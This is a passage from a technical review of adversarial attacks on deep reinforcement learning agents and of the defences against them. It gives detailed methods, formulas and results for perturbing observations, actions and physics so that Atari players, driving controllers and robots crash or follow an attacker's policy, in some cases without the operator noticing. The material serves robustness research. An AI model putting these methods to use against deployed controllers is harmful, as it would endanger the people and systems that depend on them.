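Here ‖V^π‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any state. The bound follows from adding up the loss at each step. Every Q-value has absolute value at most R + γ‖V^π‖∞, so shifting the action probabilities by α lowers the value by at most 2α times that amount. The attacker can do this at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). If the policy changes by at most K per unit of distance between observations, α is at most Kε, and the possible damage grows in proportion to the budget.

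The bound is a weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1 and state values of up to 100, a shift of only α = 0.01 gives a bound of 200, which is the full difference between the best and worst possible returns. The bound is also useless for a deterministic policy, because any two different actions are at distance 1 from each other, however similar they are. Zhang and colleagues (2020) address this by adding random noise to each action, so the distributions for nearby actions overlap.

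The experiments are consistent with the bound. At ε = 0.07, the learned attack lowered performance by 30% in MountainCar with discrete actions and by 13% with continuous actions. Russo and Proutiere attribute the difference to the smoother policies learned with continuous actions. The two versions also differ in their action sets and training algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothness. Agents with recurrent memory were also harder to attack.

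### An attack built from recordings

The attacks so far all need the victim's weights, a surrogate for its task, or practice against the victim itself. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present an attack that requires no knowledge of the victim beyond 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour. The victims were controllers trained to earn reward while keeping a separate total, the safety cost, below a limit. The attacker tries to raise that cost without knowing which safety rules define it.

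The attacker prepares three models before the attack:

- A constraint score learns to tell the recorded states from those that a learner visits in the attacker's own copy of the task. A high score marks a state that the safe demonstrator tends to avoid.
- A surrogate policy comes from the same process. It is the learner itself, after training to earn the task reward while avoiding high scores.
- A dynamics model learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the current observation and action.

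During the attack, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that maximises

ĉ( f( o_t, π_sur(o_t + δ) ) )

where π_sur is the surrogate, f the dynamics model and ĉ the constraint score. The surrogate reads the false observation, while the dynamics model starts from the true one, just as in the state-adversarial process. The attacker takes 25 gradient steps through these three models at each control step and sends the result to the real victim.

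Fan and colleagues tested three budgets in each of five simulations. The budgets apply to raw sensor values, so their sizes cannot be compared between tasks. The safety cost is roughly the number of steps in an episode on which the victim broke a rule. Episodes last up to 300 steps, or 1,001 in the driving simulator MetaDrive.

| Task | Largest budget | Safety cost without attack | Safety cost under attack |
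|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | 0.007 | 0.01 | 11.93 |
| CarCircle | 0.20 | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | 0.20 | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| DroneRun | 0.20 | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| DroneCircle | 0.05 | 0.16 | 54.82 |

The learned attack did more harm than random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and budget. In seven of those 12, it also did more harm than attacks that had access to the victim's estimates of reward and cost. Random noise did more harm on CarRun at the smallest budget and on DroneRun at the two smaller ones.

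An operator who watched only the task reward could easily miss the attack. On MetaDrive, the return stayed between 247 and 256, compared with 256.5 without an attack. On DroneRun, both the return and the violations rose with the attack budget.

The attacker can use recordings of a different controller performing the same task. In 33 tests with such recordings, the median safety cost was 1.03 times that obtained with the victim's own. Keeping one controller's logs secret therefore offers little protection if someone else has published recordings of the same task. The attacker does need a matching environment with task rewards, and Fan and colleagues did not test one whose physics differs from the victim's.

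They also attacked a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. At ε = 0.1, it left the track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with none of 5 under random noise and none of 20 without an attack. The attacker directly changed the 130 numbers that the robot's policy read, which were 128 features that an encoder had computed from the camera image, plus speed and turning rate. In this report's terms, the attack was therefore mostly on the learned features, not the camera image.

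In both the simulations and the robot experiment, the attacker has to read and overwrite the observation at every control step, before the controller acts. An attacker with recordings does not need to know the network, but still needs write access to the observations while the controller is running.

### Training agents to resist

One defence is to attack the agent during training so that it can adapt. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that a simple version of this can make the agent perform far worse. When they attacked half of the training steps on Hopper, the final return without any attack was 174, compared with 3168 after ordinary training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* explains that the attacks need to be strong enough to make the agent robust but weak enough to leave it something useful to learn from.

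They instead trained for smoothness by adding a penalty to the training objective for the largest change in the action probabilities that any permitted perturbation can cause. In Pong, with a budget of 1/255, PGD reduced an ordinary DQN agent's score from 21 to −21, the worst possible, while the regularised agent still scored 21. In Freeway, an ordinary agent's score fell from 34 to 0 and a regularised agent's from 34 to 24. On the simulated Humanoid robot, the penalty raised the return without an attack from 5271 to 6624.

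This defence gave limited protection against learned attackers. In the 2021 experiments, they lowered a regularised Hopper agent's return from 3705 to 1076, not far above the 636 of an undefended agent. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the agent and a learned attacker in alternation, gave the agent a memory, and kept the smoothness penalty. The new agent's lowest return under any of their attacks was 1772 on Hopper and 4806 on HalfCheetah.

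*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) shows that the attacker settings that work best against one agent often fail against another, so an agent can seem robust because evaluators didn't find the settings that work against it. The paper uses 2,328 learned attackers per agent, where earlier work typically used 30 to 200.

In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested several smoothness-based defences against the same number of attackers. They also corrected the constant in Zhang and colleagues' version of the damage bound, which changes the bound by about 1% at γ = 0.99. Their own methods adjust the weight of the robustness penalty automatically during training, raising it when the estimated damage exceeds a chosen tolerance. The table compares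 the original smoothness penalty with the best of these methods for each robot.

| Robot and budget | Defence | No attack | Lowest result across attack types |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | Smoothness penalty | 4903 | 3796 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | Adjusted penalty | 4983 | 4802 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | Smoothness penalty | 3555 | 1129 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | Adjusted penalty | 2617 | 1487 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | Smoothness penalty | 6129 | 401 |
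| Walker2d, 0.05 | Adjusted penalty | 5585 | 4644 |

The defended HalfCheetah agent loses less than 4% of its return under attack. The defended Hopper agent still loses more than 40%, from a lower starting return. Andam and colleagues report the agent that did best under attack out of a larger set, so a typical training run would probably do worse. Results also varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 1333 for the defended Walker2d agent.

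Making an agent more robust often reduces its ordinary performance somewhat, as on Hopper, but the Humanoid result shows that it does not have to. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites other work in which smoothness training improved both robustness and ordinary performance.

Against the attack from recordings, smoothness training again protected controllers better than training on perturbed observations. Fan and colleagues tested six defended controllers at ε = 0.10. On CarCircle, the undefended controller had a safety cost of 96.8, the three trained on perturbed observations had costs of 65 to 72, and the best smoothness-trained one had a cost of 0.8. On DroneRun, training on perturbed observations raised the cost from 66 to between 108 and 259. Smoothness training lowered it to between 0 and 29, but in one case also cut the ordinary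 return from 1137 to 553. Fan and colleagues left a third smoothness-trained controller out of the DroneRun comparison because it earned almost no reward. Adding noise to the published recordings did not consistently protect controllers, and on DroneRun it sometimes helped the attacker.

Some defences clean the agent's input without changing the agent. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, pass each observation through three filters and average the results. In a highway simulation, FGSM lowered the mean reward from 30.63 to 5.87, and the filters raised it to 18.38. However, the attack took only one gradient step and was computed without the filters. An attacker who knew about the filters could include them in the calculation, so the result is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against a determined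 opponent.

Using the same budget ε for every sensor reading assumes that a joint angle and a speed are equally easy to falsify. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) instead gives each reading its own limit, which can vary with the state. Training within any such limit prepares the agent for small errors around the true observation. A precomputed mask added to every frame can stay within the limit, but physically moving an object usually changes the image by far more.

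## Changing the camera frame versus changing the agent's stored frames

The gradient attacks by Huang and colleagues recalculate a perturbation for all 28,224 input numbers at every step of an Atari game. Only a quarter of those numbers come from the newest frame. The rest come from three earlier frames that the agent keeps in memory, so an attacker who changes them has to overwrite data inside the agent's software. *CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2020) argues that such write access is too strong an assumption. Its attacker can read the agent's weights but can change only each new frame on its way to the agent.

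### One frame in four positions

A frame stack works as a queue, so the oldest frame drops out when a new one arrives. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) calls this scheme ubiquitous. In a stack of four frames, frame 10 is the newest when the agent acts at step 10 and the oldest when it acts at step 13.

| Step | Frames in the stack | Frame 10 under a stack attack | Frame 10 under a frame attack |
|---|---|---|---|
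| 10 | 7, 8, 9, 10 | o₁₀ + a | o₁₀ + η |
| 11 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | o₁₀ + b | o₁₀ + η |
| 12 | 9, 10, 11, 12 | o₁₀ + c | o₁₀ + η |
| 13 | 10, 11, 12, 13 | o₁₀ + d | o₁₀ + η |

The stack attacker can choose a, b, c and d independently at each step to suit that step's decision. The same pixel of frame 10 can be too bright at step 10 and too dark at step 11, so the agent's record of the past can change from one step to the next. The frame attacker must choose η at step 10, before frames 11 to 13 exist, and cannot revise it.

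Each frame has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels. At every step, an attacker who can change the agent's stored frames sets all 28,224 pixel values in the four-frame stack, while an attacker who can change only the camera frame sets the 7,056 in the newest frame. The perturbations on the other 21,168 are already fixed.

This restriction matters most for motion. Suppose an agent receives a ball's position p_t in each frame and computes its speed as p_t − p_{t−1}. A stack attacker can add ε to the new position and subtract ε from the old one, which raises the apparent speed by 2ε at every step. A frame attacker who adds η_t to the position in frame t changes the speed by η_t − η_{t−1}. Over T steps these changes add up to η_T − η_0, which is at most 2ε, so the average change per step is at most 2ε/T. The frame attacker can therefore fake an occasional jump in speed but not a sustained increase, and a constant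 perturbation doesn't change the speed. Real policies also respond to the position and appearance of objects, which gives a frame attacker more to exploit.

A stack attack can also exceed its budget, as Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin point out in *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, a workshop paper on the same idea. If the software saves the altered stack and the attacker perturbs it again at each step, a frame can end up 4ε from its original, which for ε = 0.01 is 10 brightness levels instead of 2.6. This does not happen if the attacker alters only a temporary copy that the network reads.

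### One mask for each action

CopyCAT prepares one mask δ_a for each action a. Adding the mask to the newest frame should make the victim choose a, whatever the frame shows. The attacker records 10,000 frames of the victim's play and looks for the mask that maximises

average over recorded steps of log π(a | f(o_t + δ_a, earlier frames)) − α‖δ_a‖², with ‖δ_a‖∞ < ε

Here f is the function that builds the stack. The first term grows as the victim becomes more likely to choose a. The second term penalises the mask's size, with weight α. The published formula has a plus sign before the penalty. This is almost certainly a misprint, because it would reward large masks. The search resembles PGD, except that each gradient step uses eight recorded frames, because one perturbation has to work for many frames.

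In this formula the earlier frames are clean, but during an attack they carry the masks from previous steps. The first version of the paper, *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations* (2019), allowed for this by adding random noise of up to 50 brightness levels to the earlier frames while training the masks.

The attacker also needs a target policy for the victim to follow. At each step, the attacker runs the target policy on the clean frames and adds the mask for the chosen action to the new frame. If the target policy chooses left, left and fire in three successive steps, the attacker adds the "left" mask twice and then the "fire" mask. The attacker must read the current state at every step, but needs the victim's weights only beforehand, to make the masks.

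For a game with six actions and an episode of 1,000 steps, the attacks have the following numbers of free variables:

| Attack | Chosen at each step | Pixel values chosen in total |
|---|---|---|
| New perturbation of the whole stack | 28,224 pixel values | 28,224,000 |
| New perturbation of the newest frame | 7,056 pixel values | 7,056,000 |
| One mask per action | One of six masks | 42,336 |
| One constant mask | Nothing | 7,056 |

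### Making one agent play like another

Hussenot and colleagues tested the masks on DQN agents in Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid, with five victims per game and 80 episodes for each. The target policy was Rainbow, an improved version of DQN that scores higher in all three games. An attack that only disrupted the victim would lower its score, so a rise to Rainbow's level is evidence that the victim was following Rainbow's policy.

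With ε of at least 0.04 (about 10 brightness levels) and a small penalty on perturbation size, the victims consistently reached Rainbow's score. The attack made them take the intended action more than 99% of the time. Near-perfect control seems to be necessary. In Space Invaders, a weaker setting produced the intended action 85% of the time, but the score never reached Rainbow's.

The baseline was an FGSM attack that computed a new perturbation of the newest frame at every step, aiming for the same action. It produced the intended action at most about 75% of the time in Space Invaders and never reached Rainbow's score in any of the games. This comparison favours the masks, because FGSM takes only one gradient step while the attacker can optimise the masks for as long as necessary. In the 2019 version, attacks that took several gradient steps on each new frame matched more than 95% of Rainbow's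 actions in their best runs. In Space Invaders, they nearly reached Rainbow's score with a budget equivalent to about 1.5 brightness levels per pixel. The main advantage of precomputed masks is therefore how little computation they need during the game.

The attack also worked on an untrained DQN with random weights. FGSM did at least as well as the masks on this network, so untrained networks seem easier to steer. The skill came entirely from the attacker's policy, and the victim only passed that policy's choices on to the game. An operator watching the score would see it improve while the attacker was in control.

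### How much the attacker loses without the stack

In Pong, an attacker has enough time to perturb every frame. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, found that computing an FGSM perturbation took 1.3 to 2.1 milliseconds and adding a ready-made mask took 0.027 milliseconds, while the attacker had about 16 milliseconds between frames. The practical obstacle to FGSM on the full stack is therefore the need to rewrite stored frames, rather than speed.

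Tekgul and colleagues built masks that make the victim choose wrong actions. They recorded one episode and kept the states in which the victim's choice mattered most. Whenever the mask failed to change the victim's action in one of these states, they added the smallest change to the mask that would do so. They stopped once the mask worked in 95% of these states. The table gives the average scores of DQN agents at ε = 0.01.

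| Attack | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 34 |
| FGSM on the whole stack, recomputed at each step | −21 | 0 |
| Four fixed masks, one per stack position | −21 | 2.1 |
| The same mask on every frame | −19.8 | 4.0 |

The attacker thus lost very little in these games by giving up the stack. However, only the last attack clearly avoids the need for write access to the agent's stored frames. In a sliding stack, a frame moves to a new position at every step and would need a different mask each time. Tekgul and colleagues describe their agent as building a stack at every fourth frame. In that case, each frame keeps one position, and the attacker can add the four masks to the frames as they arrive.

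Constant masks do not always work this well. In Space Invaders, Hussenot and colleagues made a single mask by averaging the gradients over one recorded episode. The mask had little effect when the change to each pixel was capped. When the total change was capped instead, at the equivalent of one brightness level per pixel, the mask reduced Rainbow to the level of random play. A perturbation recomputed for every frame did the same with about a fifth of that total change.

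A mask that never changes adds no flicker to the video because, as *CIVA* notes, its variation over time is zero by construction. It can also get past defences that stop FGSM. Tekgul and colleagues tested a defence that predicts the newest frame from the three before it and acts on the prediction if the received frame leads to a suspiciously different decision. In Pong at ε = 0.01, this defence restored the score to the full 21 under FGSM but only to 0.4 under the single mask, possibly because the three earlier frames carry the same mask and the prediction reproduces it. The smoothness-trained agent of Zhang and colleagues kept its score of 21 under every attack at ε = 0.01, but the single mask lowered it to −20.6 at ε = 0.02.

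### Attacking after eavesdropping

All of these masks require the victim's weights. Hussenot and colleagues also tried a black-box version in Air Raid. The attacker trains four other DQN agents, uses them to compute 100 candidate masks per action, and keeps the candidate that works best when tested on the victim. This version was effective but weaker than the one with full access.

How well a mask transfers depends on the models involved. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tested fixed masks on simulated robot policies trained to imitate demonstrations. In a task with a can, a mask computed on a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, cut a simpler policy's success rate to 1%, compared with 72% under random noise. A mask computed on the simpler policy left the success rate of another type of policy, VQ-BeT, at 91%, compared with 93% under random noise.

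An attacker who trains substitute agents, as Huang and colleagues do, needs access to the training environment. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2020) removes this requirement. The attacker trains surrogate models using only observed signals between the victim and the environment.

| Signals the attacker reads | Surrogate model | What it predicts | Strength of the attack |
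|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | "Psychic" | The next frame | Generally the weakest, but close to the imitator in Breakout |
| Frames and rewards | "Assessor" | The return still to come | Usually needs a larger budget |
| Frames and actions | "Imitator" | The victim's action | Comparable to a surrogate trained in the environment |

The attacker computes an FGSM perturbation on one of these models and applies it to the victim. Even the next-frame model can work, because the paddle's next position in Breakout depends on the action the victim just chose. To predict that position, the model has to use some of the same features as the victim, such as the ball and the paddle.

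An attacker who reads all three kinds of signal can also choose when to attack. One model predicts the next frame for each possible action, the assessor rates each prediction, and the attacker attacks only when the ratings differ widely. This did more damage than attacking at random moments, though less than a similar method based on a surrogate trained in the environment.

The victims were DQN and PPO agents in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Small random noise alone badly hurt ordinary agents, so Inkawhich and colleagues used victims trained with such noise to make the losses reflect the attack. They plotted the average return over ten episodes at each of five budgets but did not tabulate the losses. The imitator's curves were comparable to those of the environment-trained surrogate in all four games.

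This attack needs no copy of the task, but it needs far more observation than the 20 recorded episodes that Fan and colleagues used. The attacker fills a buffer with 100,000 recorded steps, trains on it for 30 passes in batches of 64, and then refills it, for up to 2.5 million training iterations. If each iteration is one batch, the full run takes about 53 buffers, or more than 5 million steps of the victim's play.

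Inkawhich and colleagues restrict what the attacker can read but let it perturb all four frames of the stack. Their real-world example is a vehicle that sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server running the agent. An attacker on that network could change each frame as it passes but could not reach the frames already stored on the server, so the attack in this example is weaker than the one they tested.

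### When the distinction protects the agent

The difference between frame and stack is real for the wireless camera because the two are on different machines. In typical Atari software, the game, the code that prepares each frame and the stack are all in the same process, so an attacker who can run code there can overwrite the stack as easily as the incoming frame. Tekgul and colleagues point out that an attacker with write access to the agent's memory doesn't need subtle perturbations and can simply destroy the memory's contents.

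The CopyCAT experiments apply their masks to the 84 by 84 greyscale frame, after software has shrunk and converted the original 210 by 160 colour image. This follows from Hussenot and colleagues' report that an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.03 has a total size of 2.52, which is 0.03 × √7,056, and an 84 by 84 frame has 7,056 pixels. Their attacker therefore changes data that the software has already processed, though not the stack itself. An attacker at the screen or on a camera cable would have to design masks that survive the conversion, which is probably feasible because the attacker can include the shrinking step in the gradient calculation.

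Later work has applied the idea to a physical robot. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026), the attacker prepares a patch for each of four directions, and a person switches between them with a keyboard. The patches cover a quarter of the image and change pixels by up to 64/255, so they are easy to see. The attacked agents learned by imitation, not by reinforcement learning. The operators reached their own target in all 40 attempts at each of four tasks, one of which used a real wheeled robot.

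On the real robot, a patch shifted the planned movement in the intended direction in only about 75% to 97% of test images, depending on the type of policy. This was enough because the operator could correct the robot's course, whereas a wrong move in Space Invaders can lose the agent a life. Yin and colleagues needed the victim's weights to make the patches, which they inserted digitally into the camera stream. If the camera signed each frame cryptographically and the robot's computer checked the signature, an attacker between the two could no longer insert patches, but one with access to the computer's memory still could.

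## The same agents attacked through observations, actions and physics

Signing each camera frame does not protect against an attacker who changes the road surface, because the camera accurately records the altered road. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked trained agents through their observations, actions and the physics of their environment. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) published a revised version under the same title. It leaves out the action attack but gives returns as numbers, while the 2019 version shows them only as curves.

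The attacked agents in Pong, the Atari racing game Enduro and the driving simulator TORCS used DQN. The agents controlling the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Hopper used DDPG, which trains an actor network to output continuous actions and a critic network to estimate their Q-values. The physics attacks covered only TORCS and the two robots.

### Twelve attacks compared by access and knowledge

Xiao and colleagues classify 12 attacks by the component each one changes, the knowledge it requires, whether it is fast enough to run while the agent acts, and whether an attacker could make the change physically. The table merges similar entries.

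| Component changed | How the attacker finds the change | Access to the victim's network | Real-time | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | FGSM | Weights | Yes | No |
| Observation | Slower optimisation for each frame | Weights | No | No |
| Observation | Trained attack network | Weights | Yes | No |
| Observation | FGSM on a separately trained surrogate | None | Yes | No |
| Observation | FGSM on a surrogate that imitates the victim | Queries | Yes | No |
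| Observation | Gradient estimated by queries for each frame | Queries | No | No |
| Observation | One perturbation reused on later frames | Weights or queries | Yes | No |
| Action | Trained attack network | Weights | Yes | No |
| Dynamics | Search over physical parameters | Queries | Not applicable | Yes |

Some entries describe the specific method tested rather than every attack through that entry point. For example, an attacker who can replace every action doesn't need the agent's weights. Pan and colleagues also later printed an observation perturbation and tested it on a robot.

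### What missing knowledge costs

An attacker with the weights can compute the whole gradient in one pass through the network. Without them, the attacker can estimate it by querying the victim, a method known as finite differences:

∂L/∂s_i ≈ [ L(s + δe_i) − L(s − δe_i) ] / 2δ

Here e_i is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, δ is a small step, and L measures how far the victim is from choosing the action with the lowest Q-value. Each input number requires two queries, so a single channel of an 84 by 84 frame requires 2 × 84 × 84 = 14,112 queries, but the networks take four channels as input in the Atari games and 12 in TORCS.

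The attacker also has to see the victim's Q-values or action probabilities. An attacker who saw only the chosen action would learn much less, because slightly changing one pixel rarely changes the action, so most of the differences would be zero. For the two robots, the Q-values come from the critic, which a deployed robot does not need to act.

Pan and colleagues reduce the number of queries in two ways. The first is adaptive sampling, which relies on large gradients being clustered in the image:

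1. Pick some pixels at random and estimate the gradient at each.
2. Keep the pixels where its size is at least a threshold θ.
3. Estimate the gradient at their neighbours, and repeat from step 2.

This finds important pixels faster than random sampling if they are more common next to other important pixels than in the image as a whole. If the sampling finds all S pixels above the threshold, out of d in total, the summed error of the estimated gradient is at most

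S·C·δ² + (d − S)·θ

where C is a constant that depends on how curved the loss is. The first term is the finite-difference error, and the second comes from the skipped pixels. Skipping them limits the damage, because FGSM depends on adding up many small effects. To first order, leaving those pixels unchanged costs the attacker at most ε(d − S)θ of the increase in loss.

The second way to reduce queries is to reuse one perturbation, much like the constant masks in Atari games. The attacker computes it from the average gradient over some early frames and adds it to every later frame. To reduce queries further, the attacker can use only the 20% of early frames in which the Q-values vary most between actions.

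The next table shows both savings in TORCS at ε = 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. The returns cover the first 500 frames. Each total is the number of queries per frame times the number of frames used in a full 500-frame run.

| Attack | Queries per frame | Frames used | Total queries | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 571.4 |
| Random noise from frame 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 581.7 |
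| Finite differences, every frame | 14,112 | 500 | 7,056,000 | 11.9 |
| 40 rounds of sampling, every frame | 3,513 | 500 | 1,756,500 | 43.2 |
| 10 rounds of sampling, every frame | 1,233 | 500 | 616,500 | 220.6 |
| Finite differences, first 10 frames | 14,112 | 10 | 141,120 | 9.4 |
| Finite differences, 12 of the first 60 frames | 14,112 | 12 | 169,344 | 30.3 |
| 100 rounds of sampling, 12 of the first 60 frames | 5,926 | 12 | 71,112 | 28.7 |

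Together, the two methods cut the number of queries by about 99% and still remove 95% of the return. Most of the saving comes from reusing the perturbation.

The evidence for selecting frames is mixed. Using the 12 frames with the most varied Q-values reduced the agent's return to 30.3, close to the 27.4 from using all 60 frames. Using the 12 with the least varied Q-values left the return at 302.5. But using the first ten frames took fewer queries than using the selected 12 and reduced the return to 9.4. That attack also began 50 frames earlier, so the comparison is not exact.

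The attacker has to finish the queries before applying the reused perturbation, although Xiao and colleagues class it as real-time. At one millisecond per query, 71,112 queries would take 71 seconds, during which a real car could travel a long way. The attacker could instead prepare the perturbation in advance from similar frames, if a copy of the agent is available.

### How much return the observation attacks removed

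Pan and colleagues also tested smaller budgets in the other four tasks. The table shows returns at ε = 0.01, which is 2.6 brightness levels in the two games. The last column shows results for the attack that combines 100 rounds of sampling with reuse of the perturbation.

| Task | No attack | FGSM with weights | FGSM on a surrogate | Finite differences | Reused perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
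| Pong | 6 | −14 | −14 | −13 | −9 |
| Enduro | 43 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 8257 | 980 | 1022 | 1274 | 1498 |
| Hopper | 3061 | 1687 | 1694 | 1711 | 1719 |

Pan and colleagues describe these as returns over the first 500 frames. But for HalfCheetah and Hopper, the returns without an attack match those Xiao and colleagues report for full 1,000-step episodes, so the rows for these two robots may cover whole episodes.

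How much the attacker knew made little difference to the damage at this budget. On Hopper, scores under the four attacks were within 32 points of one another. The surrogate needed no queries to the victim, but the attacker trained it in the same environment and with the same algorithm as the victim, which favours the attack.

The differences were larger on HalfCheetah at ε = 0.005. The reused perturbation had no effect, leaving a return of 8264, while finite differences lowered it to 6174, FGSM with the victim's weights to 3448, and the surrogate attack to 2150. Other attacks can therefore do more damage than a single FGSM step with full access.

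A low return can also have different causes. The TORCS reward combines progress along the road with collision penalties, so a car that barely moves and one that drives well before crashing can have similar returns. Xiao and colleagues separated the two parts and found that their trained attack network caused many more crashes than FGSM, a difference that matters more to a passenger than the total return.

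### The action attack

In the action attack, a second network reads the state and adds a correction to the victim's Q-values, which can change which action has the highest value. Xiao and colleagues train this network to minimize the victim's return. They report that the attack worked in the Atari games, TORCS and the robot tasks, and did more damage when larger corrections were allowed.

This attack takes place inside the victim's software before the agent picks an action, so it is a poor match for their practical example, an attacker who alters Bluetooth commands on the way to a motor. That attacker could change the command directly and would have no access to the Q-values. *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* notes that researchers have studied action attacks less than observation attacks and have rarely compared the two.

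### Searching for harmful physics

In the dynamics attack, the victim receives accurate observations, but its actions have different effects from those it learned. The attacker can change the mass and inertia of the robots' body parts (32 numbers for HalfCheetah and 20 for Hopper). In TORCS, the attacker can change ten numbers that describe the road's friction and bumps. The changes stay within 10% of the original values.

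The attacker tries to bring the victim to a chosen state s*, such as a Hopper that has fallen over, at a chosen step t. To do this, the attacker searches for the physical parameters M that minimise the expected distance ‖s* − s_t(M)‖, where s_t(M) is the state the victim reaches at step t under M. Gradients are of little use here because the simulator usually provides no derivative of the final state with respect to a mass or a friction coefficient.

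Pan and colleagues therefore train a second DDPG agent to do the search. It takes the current parameters as input and proposes a change within the limit. The victim then acts under the new physics, and the searching agent receives the reward 1/‖s* − s_t(M)‖. The baseline tries random parameters within the same limit. The table gives the remaining distance to the target, and lower is better for the attacker.

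| Task | Random search | Trained search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7.91 | 5.76 | 27% |
| Hopper | 1.89 | 0.0017 | 99.9% |
| TORCS | 25.02 | 22.75 | 9% |

The trained search reached the target almost exactly on Hopper but was only slightly better than random search in TORCS. The reward may partly explain the difference. In TORCS, reducing the distance to the target from 25.02 to 22.75 raises the reward only from 0.040 to 0.044, so the searching agent gets little sign of progress. On Hopper, the reward rises from 0.5 to almost 600.

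These distances are hard to interpret on their own. They combine different physical quantities, so 5.76 on HalfCheetah is not necessarily closer than 22.75 in TORCS. The results also omit the distance under unchanged physics, which would show how far the attack moved the victim toward the target. The targets came from runs under other altered physics, so at least one set of parameters could reach each target, though perhaps not within the 10% limit.

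The experiments measure observation attacks by lost return and dynamics attacks by distance to a target state, so their results cannot show which type of attack is more harmful, even for the same agent.

### Whether physics attacks are the more realistic threat

Both versions of the paper argue that the dynamics attack is the more realistic risk, because the attacker needs access only to the environment, not the agent's software. The argument is convincing in the case of road surfaces, because someone can pour oil on a road without touching the car's computer, and no check on the camera feed would detect the attack.

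Changing the physics is less realistic for the robots, because changing the mass of a robot's leg requires access to its body, and setting 20 masses and inertias independently would probably mean rebuilding it. The near-perfect result on Hopper therefore comes from the less realistic attack, while the road attack, which is easier to carry out, gained the least over random search.

The attack also needs more preparation than the argument implies. The attacker must run the victim many times under different physics, which doesn't require the weights but in practice requires a working copy of the agent and an accurate simulator. An error of a few per cent in the simulator's friction is a large part of the 10% budget. An attacker who only wants the car to crash, and doesn't mind where, could succeed with much less precision, but the experiments do not measure this.

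Ordinary rain can change a road's friction by more than 10%. A driving agent that fails after a 10% change would be unsafe even without an attacker, which is why much of the research on altered physics is about training rather than security.

### Observation and environment attacks on one scale

Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared the two entry points directly. Their victim was a PPO agent driving on a simulated four-lane highway. It observed its own speed and position across the road, together with the relative positions and speeds of nearby cars. PPO also trains a critic V(x), which estimates the future return from observation x. The attacker uses its gradient to find a small change that makes the situation worse:

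x′ = x − ε ∇V(x) / ‖∇V(x)‖

Suppose the critic's estimate rises by 3 per unit of distance to the car ahead and falls by 4 per unit of closing speed. The gradient is (3, −4), with length 5. With ε = 0.05, the attacker reduces the distance by 0.03 and raises the closing speed by 0.04. In the observation attack, the agent receives these altered values, but the cars' actual positions and speeds don't change. In the environment attack, the simulator changes the other car's position and speed to match x′, so the agent's observation is accurate.

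Schott, Hajri and Lamprier describe this as disturbing the dynamics, but the attacker changes the environment state and leaves the physical rules alone. They also tested a version that uses the actor's gradient to make the agent's preferred action less likely. This gives four attacks with the same budget:

| Entry point | Guided by the critic | Guided by the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Environment state | Most harmful of the four | Less harmful |
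| Observation | Least harmful of the four | More harmful than the critic-guided version |

Both environment attacks did more damage than both observation attacks. This reverses the grid world result, where the state attack did the least damage. For environment attacks, the critic is a better guide than the actor because it identifies situations that are actually dangerous. An observation attack guided by the critic only makes a safe situation look dangerous, and the agent may respond by slowing down unnecessarily. To cause harm through false observations, the attacker has to make the agent choose a bad action, so the actor is the more useful guide.

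Defining both attacks by the same x′ limits them equally at each step, but not over a whole episode. A false observation never differs from the truth by more than ε, but changes to the environment can add up. If the attacker moves the car ahead 0.03 closer at every step, the gap shrinks by 0.3 over ten steps, unless that car's driver corrects for it. This accumulation may explain part of the environment attack's advantage. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier report similar results for FlappyBird, but they show this comparison only for the highway, as curves averaged over five training runs.

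The environment attack requires access to the critic, full control of the simulator, and a known way to turn an altered observation into a valid state. That conversion is easy when the observation is a short list of positions and speeds but much harder when it is a camera image. These requirements are reasonable for a developer training an agent, but not for an outside attacker.

### Training against disturbances

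The best-known training method of this kind is robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017. Two agents learn together in a simulator. One performs the task, while the other applies disturbance forces and receives the negative of the first agent's reward. The idea is older than that paper. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) traces work on added disturbances from Morimoto and Doya in 2005 through 2025.

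Pan and colleagues object that Pinto's team chose the possible disturbances by hand and needed an accurate model of the environment. The search by Pan's team has much the same limitations, since they also choose which parameters the attacker can change and run the victim in a simulator.

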